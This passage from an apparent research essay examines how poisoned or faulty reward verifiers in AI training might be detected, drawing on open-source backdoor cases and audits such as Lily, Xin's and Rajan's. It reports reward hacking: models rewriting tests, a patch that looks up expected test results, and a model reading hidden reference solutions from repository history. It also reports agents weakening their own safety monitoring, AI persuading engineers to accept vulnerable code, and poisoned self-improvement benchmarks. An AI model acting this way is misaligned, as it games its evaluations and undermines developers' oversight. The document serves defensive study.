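Lily builds on fuzzing, in which a testing tool feeds a program many automatically varied inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. Some projects already run a fuzzer for about ten minutes after each change to look for crashes. A backdoor can work without causing a crash, so Lily instead monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program.

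1. Lily runs the new version on inputs saved from earlier rounds of testing. It notes which kinds of system call each input causes, and treats these combinations as normal.
2. It fuzzes the new version for ten minutes, looking for an input that causes some other combination.
3. It runs that input on the old version too. If the old version behaves differently, Lily reports a possible backdoor.
4. It lists the changed lines that are most likely responsible.

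For example, in 2011 attackers replaced a release of vsFTPd, a file-transfer server, with one that gave full control of the machine to anybody whose username contained ":)". When the researchers tested Lily on this release, the fuzzer eventually tried such a username, and the server made a combination of system calls it had never made before. Lily's report pointed to seven of the 1,407 lines that differed from the previous release.

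Harmless updates often introduce new behavior, and some harmless programs behave unusually, so Lily raises an alarm only for behavior that is both new and unusual. The researchers tested the two conditions separately on 432 harmless commits and 50 harmless releases, with 20 runs for each.

| What raises an alarm | False alarms on commits | False alarms on releases |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual behavior | 14% | 20% |
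| New behavior | 10% | 58% |
| Behavior that is both | 0.2% | 4.3% |

Two releases of one sound library produced 40 of the 43 false alarms on releases, so most projects would have a false-alarm rate below 4.3%.

Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on 13 commits and 50 releases that contained backdoors. Lily detected the backdoor in 90% of runs on commits and 83% of runs on releases, and it detected every backdoor at least once in 20 attempts.

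Even at these rates, most alarms would be false. If 1 commit in 10,000 is sabotage, as before, then in 10,000 commits Lily would have a 90% chance of catching the one bad commit and would raise about 20 false alarms. An alarm would therefore be about 22 times as likely to be false as true. Maintainers could probably tolerate that, because 20 alarms are few and each report highlights about a dozen lines or fewer.

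The detection rates are weaker evidence about deniable backdoors. Only three of the 13 backdoors came from real attacks, and the xz backdoor was not among them. The other ten came from a collection of synthetic examples. Nearly all 13 respond to a secret input by doing something blatant, such as running an attacker's commands, so they resemble the explicit backdoors that Thomas and Francillon found impossible to deny. Fuzzing also reached only about 32% of the lines on average across 337 commits, mostly because the projects' own test set-ups were limited. Lily examines only new changes, so a backdoor already in the code needs a separate audit.

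What Lily finds can be strong evidence of intent. For example, nobody would accidentally write code that opens an administrator's session in response to a smiley face. An alarm alone is not strong evidence, because Lily has also raised alarms for large merges and for a rewrite of a program's memory management.

Another check compares compiled programs without running them. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) had language models summarize the differences between liblzma from xz 5.4.7 and from the backdoored 5.6.0, then decide whether the update was malicious. GPT-5 correctly classified it as malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini did too when given GPT-5's summaries, but classified the update as harmless when using its own. The attack was already famous, so the models may have learned about it in training, and a single known attack can't show how often they would flag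 a harmless update as malicious.

### Answers whose correctness is already known

Lily looks for faults that give someone access to a machine. A faulty verifier typically just returns the wrong score, so the natural check is to give it answers whose correct scores are known.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audited four configurations of mathematics checkers by running rewritten solutions through them. Some rewrites kept the solution's value and others changed it, for instance by adding 1, so a checker was wrong if it rejected the first kind or accepted the second. With 43 kinds of rewriting and 4,990 solutions, the audit produced 307,420 verdicts without a person having to mark anything.

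The detailed results show why the four checkers accepted such different shares of the equivalent answers. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the wrongful rejections, and even a full stop at the end of an answer could cause one. Another checker returned no verdict on 12.7% of equivalent answers but judged the rest correctly. These faults need different repairs, and an overall error rate would not distinguish them.

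Averages also obscured the fault in the one checker that accepted answers that were off by one. It accepted 16% of them overall, but none for solutions below 10,000 and all of them above that. The cause was a tolerance of one part in 10,000, which somebody could easily choose in good faith. A developer who found such a sharp threshold might well suspect a planted trigger, and the test would have given the same result if a saboteur had chosen the tolerance.

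A similar method works for programs that grade scientific results. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, took correct outputs for 40 tasks and spoiled them in known ways, for example by scaling the numbers or shuffling the rows. Of the 40 graders, 35 accepted nothing clearly wrong. Four were too tolerant, and one checked so little that a table with its main results missing still got full marks. An AI agent told to cheat the graders had finished four of these five tasks and failed to cheat on any of them. The two methods evidently find different faults, so it makes sense to use both.

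For coding tasks, the known answer is the fix that the project's developers made. Rajan asked models to write wrong patches that would still pass the tests, then ran each patch that passed beside the real fix to see whether they behaved differently. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches, one that behaved differently passed the tests on 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share was 57.8%, so a low rate may mean only that the attacker was weak. Some of these patches may also be legitimate alternatives to the real fix. The rates were 8.2% and 21.8% when Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the bug report describes.

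These audits can also be wrong. An earlier version of Rajan's audit put the first rate at 28.6%, and the survey by Gupta and Joshi gives almost the same figure. But on three of the 14 tasks that the earlier version flagged, the supposedly wrong patches were the correct fix. That version also used a language model's output to report that new tests had repaired 9 of 11 faulty tasks. When Rajan ran the tests, they had repaired only one of the seven tasks that the model had classified as repaired.

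All these methods find a deliberate fault as readily as an accidental one, provided that a test happens to touch it.

### Comparing independent verifiers

Developers can also run several verifiers on the same answers and investigate any disagreements, without needing to know the right answers in advance. In Xin's audit, the other three configurations rejected every off-by-one answer, so a comparison would have exposed the faulty checker as soon as the answers included a large enough number.

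A disagreement between verifiers doesn't show which one is wrong. If verifiers disagree as often as the two configurations of one library did, a rare and serious fault would be hard to find among the trivial ones. Sorting the disagreements by type would help, since most of those between the two configurations involved formatting.

Agreement between verifiers can also mislead, because they may share a weakness. Spaces and punctuation were among the two biggest sources of failure for all four configurations. Language-model judges have the same problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models made such similar mistakes that together they were worth about two independent votes.

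Comparing verifiers should work particularly well against a saboteur who can alter only one of them. It reveals little about motive, because honest programmers also make mistakes that nobody else makes.

### Auditing the answers that got rewards

A verifier can do well on prepared answers and still fail on the answers a model writes. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that, without stored solutions, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. They recommend measuring errors on the model's own answers at the start and end of training.

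The most direct check is to have a person judge answers that the verifier has already accepted or rejected. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements, using verifiers written by another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. One of the researchers, who had graduate training in mathematics, judged 177 of the trained model's answers, 101 that the verifiers had accepted and 76 that they had rejected. None of these answers pointed to a faulty verifier.

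That is reassuring about common faults, but even with no errors among 101 accepted answers, the true rate of wrongly accepted ones could be as high as about 3%. The project also covered 3,485 theorems, each with its own verifier. The 177 answers can have tested only a small part of these verifiers, so a single poisoned one would probably have gone undetected.

Rajan's audit was larger because it was mostly automated. It examined patches that had passed their tests and that developers had used to train a coding model. It ran 873 that were not identical to the real fix, and 19.4% gave a different result on a case described in the bug report. A language model then judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. A second model, which was not given the first one's verdicts, agreed on most of these and added others, so the rate could be between 6.4% and 10.5%. In two other public training sets, the first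 figure was 5.4% and 2.3%. No person checked these verdicts, so they are less certain than those from a human audit of the same size would be.

Reading incorrect patches can give evidence of intent, though not necessarily the intent of whoever wrote the verifier. One patch recognized the random numbers that a test used and looked up the expected results in a table. This shows that whatever wrote the patch was trying to pass the test rather than solve the problem, but not why the test was so easy to fool.

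Two of the nine wrong fixes in the last training set had a more unusual cause. The tests for those tasks checked only unrelated work, so a patch that ignored the reported bug still earned the full reward. This happened because the original developers had bundled several changes together, and the tests covered the wrong ones. Someone looking for sabotage would still find such tests very suspicious.

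Developers can run some of these checks before training starts. According to Gupta and Joshi, one team found that 16 sample answers per task were enough to predict where weak tests would reward wrong programs. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the problem.

### Signs of reward hacking in the records

A training run can produce far more answers than people can read, so researchers use language models to search the records for reward hacking. If a model has learned to exploit a fault that developers didn't know about, its behavior may lead them to it.

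*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, ICML 2026) tests how well reward hacks can be detected. Its benchmark contains 517 records of a coding assistant at work. In 249, the assistant behaves honestly, and in the rest it uses one or more of 54 kinds of hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the records, and three software engineers checked them.

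The researchers showed each detector records one at a time, then in groups of up to ten so that it could contrast them, much as group-relative training compares several answers to one question. The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single records and 63% on groups of ten. These scores are macro F1, which averages performance on hacked and honest records and penalizes both misses and false accusations, though the paper sometimes describes them as the share of hacks detected. Claude Opus 4.5 made no false accusations on single records but missed most of the hacks, and it improved by 34 points when it could compare records.

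Detectors were fairly good at identifying hacks that left visible traces in the code, such as an edited test. They did much worse when they had to understand what the user wanted to recognize the hack. They often treated the user's acceptance of a bad solution in the record as proof that nothing was wrong. They also tended to dismiss deliberately poor solutions as engineering deficiencies, the same excuse that someone who planted a deniable backdoor would use.

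The detectors did better when more of the group was honest. This suggests that comparison works best early in training, while a hack is still rare, because once a model uses it in nearly every answer, few honest answers remain to compare against. The records were artificial, however. The detectors also all date from January 2026 or earlier, so current models may do considerably better.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) looks for hacking that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning by measuring how much reasoning the model needs to earn its reward, on the principle that exploiting a loophole takes less effort than solving the problem. Grouping answers by this measure can also reveal loopholes that nobody listed in advance, which would be useful against a poisoned verifier. An AI agent can also investigate a whole training run. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, such an agent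 flagged all six runs in which the model had exploited a biased judge.

These methods miss any fault that the model hasn't learned to exploit. They can also miss a verifier that wrongly rejects good answers, since the model then has nothing to gain by cheating.

### What a positive result says about intent

| Check | Does it work equally well on mistakes and sabotage? | What a positive result adds about intent |
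|---|---|---|
| Signed commits | No, they detect false identities | A proven forgery is strong evidence of deception |
| Reproducible builds and archive comparison | Yes, if the fault entered after the code left the repository | A little, because somebody has to explain the difference |
| Lily | No, it looks for behavior typical of backdoors | Sometimes a great deal, depending on the behavior |
| Answers of known correctness | Yes | Almost nothing |
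| Comparison of verifiers | Yes, if their faults are independent | Almost nothing |
| Audits of rewarded answers | Yes | Something about the model, little about the verifier's author |
| Reward-hack detection | Yes, if the model has learned to exploit the fault | The same |

The checks that work best on reward code provide the least evidence of intent. After one of these checks detects a fault, a developer still has to find out who introduced it, what reason they gave, and whether that reason was true.

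## What carries over from open-source backdoors to reward code?

When the Linux and xz developers had to answer such questions, they could search years of public messages and dated commits. No poisoned verifier has been found in real use, so nobody knows how a similar inquiry into reward code would go, and the three cases can only suggest an answer by comparison.

Other papers make parts of this comparison. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) likens malicious updates to the packages that AI agents depend on to the SolarWinds and xz attacks. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) study a case closer to reward code. They poisoned the benchmarks (sets of tasks with automatic scoring) that some coding agents use to improve themselves, and compared the result with a backdoored compiler from 1984. Much of the rest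 of the comparison is inference, as marked in the last column of this table.

| Question | Open-source projects | Reward code | Basis for the answer on reward code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a small fault look ordinary? | Yes | Yes | Measured (Xin) |
| Are honest faults common? | Yes | Yes | Measured (Gupta and Joshi) |
| Do trusted authors face fewer checks? | Yes, in the xz case | Probably | Inference |
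| Are records better evidence of intent than the code? | Often | Probably, where they exist | Inference |
| What sets off the harm? | Usually someone who knows about the backdoor | Training | Measured (Egashira and colleagues) |
| Can an accidental fault get worse by itself? | Rarely | Yes | Measured (Khalifa and colleagues) |
| Does correcting the code end the harm? | Usually, once users update | Not in a model already trained | Partly measured, in coding agents (Roesner and Kohno) |
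| Who can read the code? | Anyone | Often only the owner's staff | Inference |
| Can the owner test it on known answers? | Sometimes | Often | Measured (Xin; Arunkumar and colleagues) |

### What probably carries over

A verifier fault can be as small as the missing equals sign in the 2003 attempt to backdoor the Linux kernel. For example, the off-by-one errors in Xin's audit came from a single setting.

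Reviewers of reward code also have to consider that an overly lenient setting may be a deliberate choice its author would defend, a possibility that rarely arises with the kernel. People disagree about how lenient a verifier should be, whereas no kernel developer could argue that wait4 should grant administrator rights. Thomas and Francillon's definitions are therefore harder to apply to reward code, because they depend on what the developer intended, and often nobody has written down what a verifier should accept.

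Accidental faults are common in reward code, so a fault alone should be weak evidence of sabotage there too. But the odds of 1,470 to 1 don't transfer directly, because they came from the share of commits that were faulty, whereas audits of reward code count wrong verdicts or tasks with weak tests. There seems to be no published figure for the share of verifier changes that introduce a fault.

Jia Tan earned trust through two years of useful work, while a company's employees have some from the start. *AI Integrity* points out that insiders already have access and know where monitoring is weak, though the threat of prosecution deters some of them. In all three open-source cases, the people behind the sabotage or attempted sabotage used borrowed or apparently invented names, and Jia Tan could disappear after Freund's message. Employees work under their real names and can't easily disappear,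 so they have more need of an innocent explanation. If this inference is right, deniable faults could make up a larger share of sabotage inside companies than in open-source projects.

Some reward code is public, however. Developers can download test suites, checkers and whole training environments, and the xz case applies to these almost unchanged. Kokkonis and colleagues sort attacks on open-source projects into malicious commits, tampered release packages and compromised dependencies. Any of these attacks could affect reward code that uses public components.

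Provenance records should help with reward code as they did in 2003, when the strongest evidence of malice was that the log entries had bypassed BitKeeper. But a verifier's verdicts also depend on its stored solutions, its tests and, if it is a language model, its instructions. A record that covers only the program would not show a change to any of these.

Training is harder to document than a software build. A complete record, as *AI Integrity* describes it, would include the model's internal numbers, the random seeds and the data at every step, and would probably take up too much storage. If a build is reproducible, any difference between two copies needs an explanation. But two training runs normally produce different models even without tampering, so auditors who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play.

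The verifier itself is easier to check afterwards. An owner who kept the answers and rewards from a run can rescore the answers with a reviewed copy of the verifier, then investigate every reward that changes. This works less well for language-model judges, whose verdicts can vary by chance.

### Where training changes the problem

A software backdoor usually does nothing until someone who knows about it supplies the right input. The xz backdoor, for example, required the holder of a private key to connect. A faulty verifier can take effect whenever training uses it, without further action by the person who wrote it, so investigators may have no secret input or later connection to use as evidence.

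A saboteur who poisons reward code also loses some control over the result. The xz backdoor would have worked the same way on every suitable machine, but what a model learns from a bad reward is hard to predict. Most of the models that Khalifa and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning alone never exploited the test they could rewrite. The results of Roesner and Kohno's attack also varied between models. One model built a tool that produced insecure code and then never used it. Another used such tools almost every time, and all 60 of its test solutions were insecure. Roesner and Kohno also had to modify one of the three agent systems before their attack worked on it.

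An accidental security hole in the kernel usually does no harm until someone finds it, and CVE-2019-12819 stayed there for five years. During training, a model can come across an accidental fault in reward code that nobody was looking for, because it tries so many answers.

Roesner and Kohno found an unintentional flaw whose effect depends on the model. Two published agent systems kept the tests and reference solutions out of the agent's working files but left them in the repository's history. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found them there and used them to cheat, which the older models in the original research may not have done. The developers of one system confirmed the problem and the proposed fix. Scoring code that worked well with last year's model may therefore fail with this year's, even if nobody has changed the code.

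A fault's usefulness to an attacker is weaker evidence of intent in reward code than in the kernel. Accidental kernel faults occur wherever programmers are careless, so one that helps an attacker is somewhat more likely to be deliberate. In reward code, training selects for the faults that increase reward. Many of the accidents that developers notice will therefore look deliberately chosen, and serious damage to a model is poor evidence that anyone planned it.

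### Fewer readers, better tests

Freund was an outsider to the xz project, and he could trace the backdoor because the project's source code and release archives were public. An outsider can't stumble on a fault in a company's private verifier. But making code public doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it carefully, as McVoy complained after the 2003 attempt.

The owner of a verifier can partly make up for this by testing it on answers with known correct scores. Before training anything, Arunkumar and colleagues prepared accurate explanations and padded or wrong ones for each of 60 access requests. They measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error.

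| Verifier | Preferred the worse explanation | Effect of training with it |
|---|---|---|
| Checks only whether the response says "allow" or "block" correctly | 50.4% | The model soon had almost nothing to learn from |
| Accepts any set of features that is enough to settle the decision | 20.8% | The model padded its explanations |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 14.3% | The model learned less |
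| Works from rules with an important one missing | 4.2% | Little harm |

The missing rule changed the correct decision for about 10% of all possible requests, yet the verifier still ranked most explanations in the right order. The researchers could predict the type of problem, but not how serious it would be, from this error rate, the verifier's tendency to score too high or too low, and a short trial run. The method also requires knowing the true scores, and it can't reveal that a verifier scores padded answers too high unless some of the prepared answers are padded.

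*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) proposes using today's models to prepare verifiers for more capable future models. One model looks for ways to earn the reward without doing the task, and another studies what the first one found and suggests repairs. The attacking model can read the verifier's code, to make up for being weaker than later models. The procedure also keeps the verifier in a separate workspace and copies over only the files the agent was supposed to produce. That separation should prevent the kind of cheating seen in *Countdown-Code*, where models rewrote the test.

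### Thompson's compiler

The best-known example of harm that persists despite clean source code is a compiler backdoor. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) described altering a C compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the login program of the Unix operating system. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed, so he also made the compiler add the alterations to every new copy of itself, then removed them from the source. Recompiling the clean source didn't remove the backdoor, because the old compiler put it back each time.

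Thompson said that such an alteration would be called a "bug" if it were accidental, but should be called a "Trojan horse" because it was deliberate. He concluded that no amount of checking source code would protect people from untrusted code, and suggested that trusting whoever wrote it may be more important.

Similarly, developers can correct every line of faulty reward code and still have the effects of the fault in a model trained with it. *AI Integrity* contrasts a changed line of code, which security tools can flag, with poisoned data, which becomes part of what a model has learned and leaves no obvious trace. A poisoned verifier is a code change that affects what the model learns, so it should be easiest to catch before training.

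The analogy fails in two other ways. Thompson's compiler passed its backdoor on exactly to every copy, but a new model doesn't inherit an older one's behavior unless developers build it from the older model, train it on that model's answers or use that model to write the training code. Developers also routinely save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to one saved before the fault. They lose the later training but don't have to find the harm inside the model.

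Further training might also remove a bad habit, though it can't be relied on to do so, whereas recompiling never cleaned Thompson's compiler. One threat in *Malice in Agentland* (2025) is a backdoor that survives later training on clean data. Roesner and Kohno tested something similar with their coding agents, which rewrite their own instructions and tools while the underlying model stays the same. They took one contaminated agent from each system, let it keep improving itself with a different benchmark, and then gave it ordinary tasks.

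| Benchmark used afterwards | Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | Self-Improving Coding Agent | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned one again | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| A clean version | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| One written to remove this particular fault | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are insecure solutions out of 30. The clean benchmark made no real difference because it did not penalize insecure code. Only the benchmark written with knowledge of the fault worked, and two of the three agents still kept some of the harmful material.

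That material consisted of readable instructions and tools, which a person could delete. A habit in a model's weights is harder to delete, and the experiment doesn't show how long one would last. The reason for the persistence probably still applies to RLVR, because a corrected verifier discourages a habit only if the habit lowers the reward. The model that Egashira and colleagues taught to open with "Certainly" would lose little reward by continuing. Their model that made up the output of Python programs would lose much more, but it got so few answers right that every answer in most groups would score zero, leaving it little to learn from.

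Compilers also have a remedy that trained models lack. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of machine-learning backdoors, cites diverse double-compiling, a method David Wheeler published in 2005. An auditor compiles the suspect compiler's source with an independent compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has no backdoor, the final file should be identical to the one it produces from its own source. Training has no single correct result to use for such a comparison.

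### When a model writes the reward code

All three cases concern code that people are thought to have written, but AI now writes much of the code at the leading laboratories. *AI Integrity* cites Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, who reported that AI wrote all of his code contributions in December 2025. According to Roesner and Kohno, Claude Code also writes much of its own later versions, which people then review. Models write reward code too, as Gemini did for the theorem verifiers. A person may still have to approve the code, but *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes a scenario in which an AI persuades an engineer at a leading laboratory to accept vulnerable code.

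When a person only approved code that a model wrote, the name on the commit is even weaker evidence of who introduced a fault. A useful record would also identify the model, its version and the instructions it was given. *AI Integrity* recommends recording which model generated each piece of synthetic training data, and the same practice would make sense for verifiers.

A company can also save everything an agent read and did, which is more than anyone knows about most human contributors, but it may still be unable to tell why the agent did it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring during routine work, but it could not say whether the cause was benign.

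A fault in code written by a model has more possible explanations than one in code written by a person. The model may have made a mistake, or somebody may have told it to add the fault. It may have learned in training that tests which pass easily earn rewards, or it may be pursuing a goal that its developers didn't intend. *AI Integrity* warns that a model with such goals, if it writes code at an AI company, would have ample opportunity to tamper with its successor's training unless safeguards prevent it. Harm could then pass from one generation of models to the next, much as it did with Thompson's compiler.

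Repeated faults are also weaker evidence of malice in reward code than in open-source software. In April 2021 the kernel developers became more suspicious with every bug they found in the Minnesota group's work. But one model may write thousands of verifiers and make the same honest mistake in many of them.

Investigators can give a model the same task a hundred times and count how often the fault appears, which they can't do with a person. If it appears just as often in code that has nothing to do with training, it is probably an ordinary weakness of the model. A fault that appeared only in reward code would be more worrying, though it might just mean that the model is worse at writing verifiers. The test also depends on the model behaving the same way when people are investigating it.

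Having other models review the code is only a partial solution. One of the systems that Roesner and Kohno attacked sends each proposed change to three AI reviewers, and they let the harmful changes through. In one run the agent called its own change a "security anti-pattern" and proposed softening it, but the reviewers asked only for simpler wording and the change stayed. When the researchers added a reviewer whose only job was security, it approved the first harmful proposal, partly because a safer version would have failed the benchmark, but it stopped the next one.

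### The case against the comparison

Three cases from two projects are a very small sample, and one of the cases was an academic experiment. They are known only because someone discovered them or the researchers published, so they may be a poor guide to sabotage in general. Banerjee, who co-wrote *AI Integrity*, says the most successful sabotage operations are "precisely the ones we never hear about". Kokkonis and colleagues think only luck and manual review stopped the known attempts to backdoor widely used open-source software.

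The aims differ as well. The 2003 intruder and whoever was behind Jia Tan apparently wanted control of other people's computers, and the Minnesota researchers wanted to publish a paper. Someone who poisoned a verifier would want to change how a model behaves, and might find it easier to poison the training data. *AI Integrity* doubts that criminals would bother, because corrupting a model earns little compared with stealing it or demanding a ransom. So poisoned verifiers may be extremely rare. If so, the comparison could do more harm than good by encouraging developers to suspect colleagues over ordinary bugs, as happened to Pakki.

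These are good reasons not to use the three cases to estimate how common poisoned verifiers are or what a typical one looks like. Adding more known cases wouldn't help much. Kokkonis and colleagues also describe an attack on ProFTPD, another file-transfer server, but that attack, like the one on vsFTPd, used a hard-coded backdoor, so we can learn little from it about faults that could pass for mistakes.

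The conclusion that reviewers often can't determine intent from code alone is better supported, because it rests largely on honest mistakes. Dozens of the re-reviewed Minnesota commits were faulty, and experienced developers took some of them for sabotage. Selection doesn't weaken this conclusion either, since unrecognized sabotage is presumably better disguised than the known cases. The saboteur's aim also makes little difference to a reviewer who has only the patch.

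Developers don't need to suspect anyone to test a verifier on known answers. Accidental bugs are common and harmful enough to justify the effort even if nobody ever poisons a verifier.

The claim about provenance is harder to defend. Both the 2003 change and the xz backdoor arrived in odd ways, which may be part of why people recognized them as sabotage. A deniable fault that arrived by the normal route would probably have passed for a mistake. Odd records can be strong evidence of sabotage, but we can't tell from the known cases how often saboteurs leave them.
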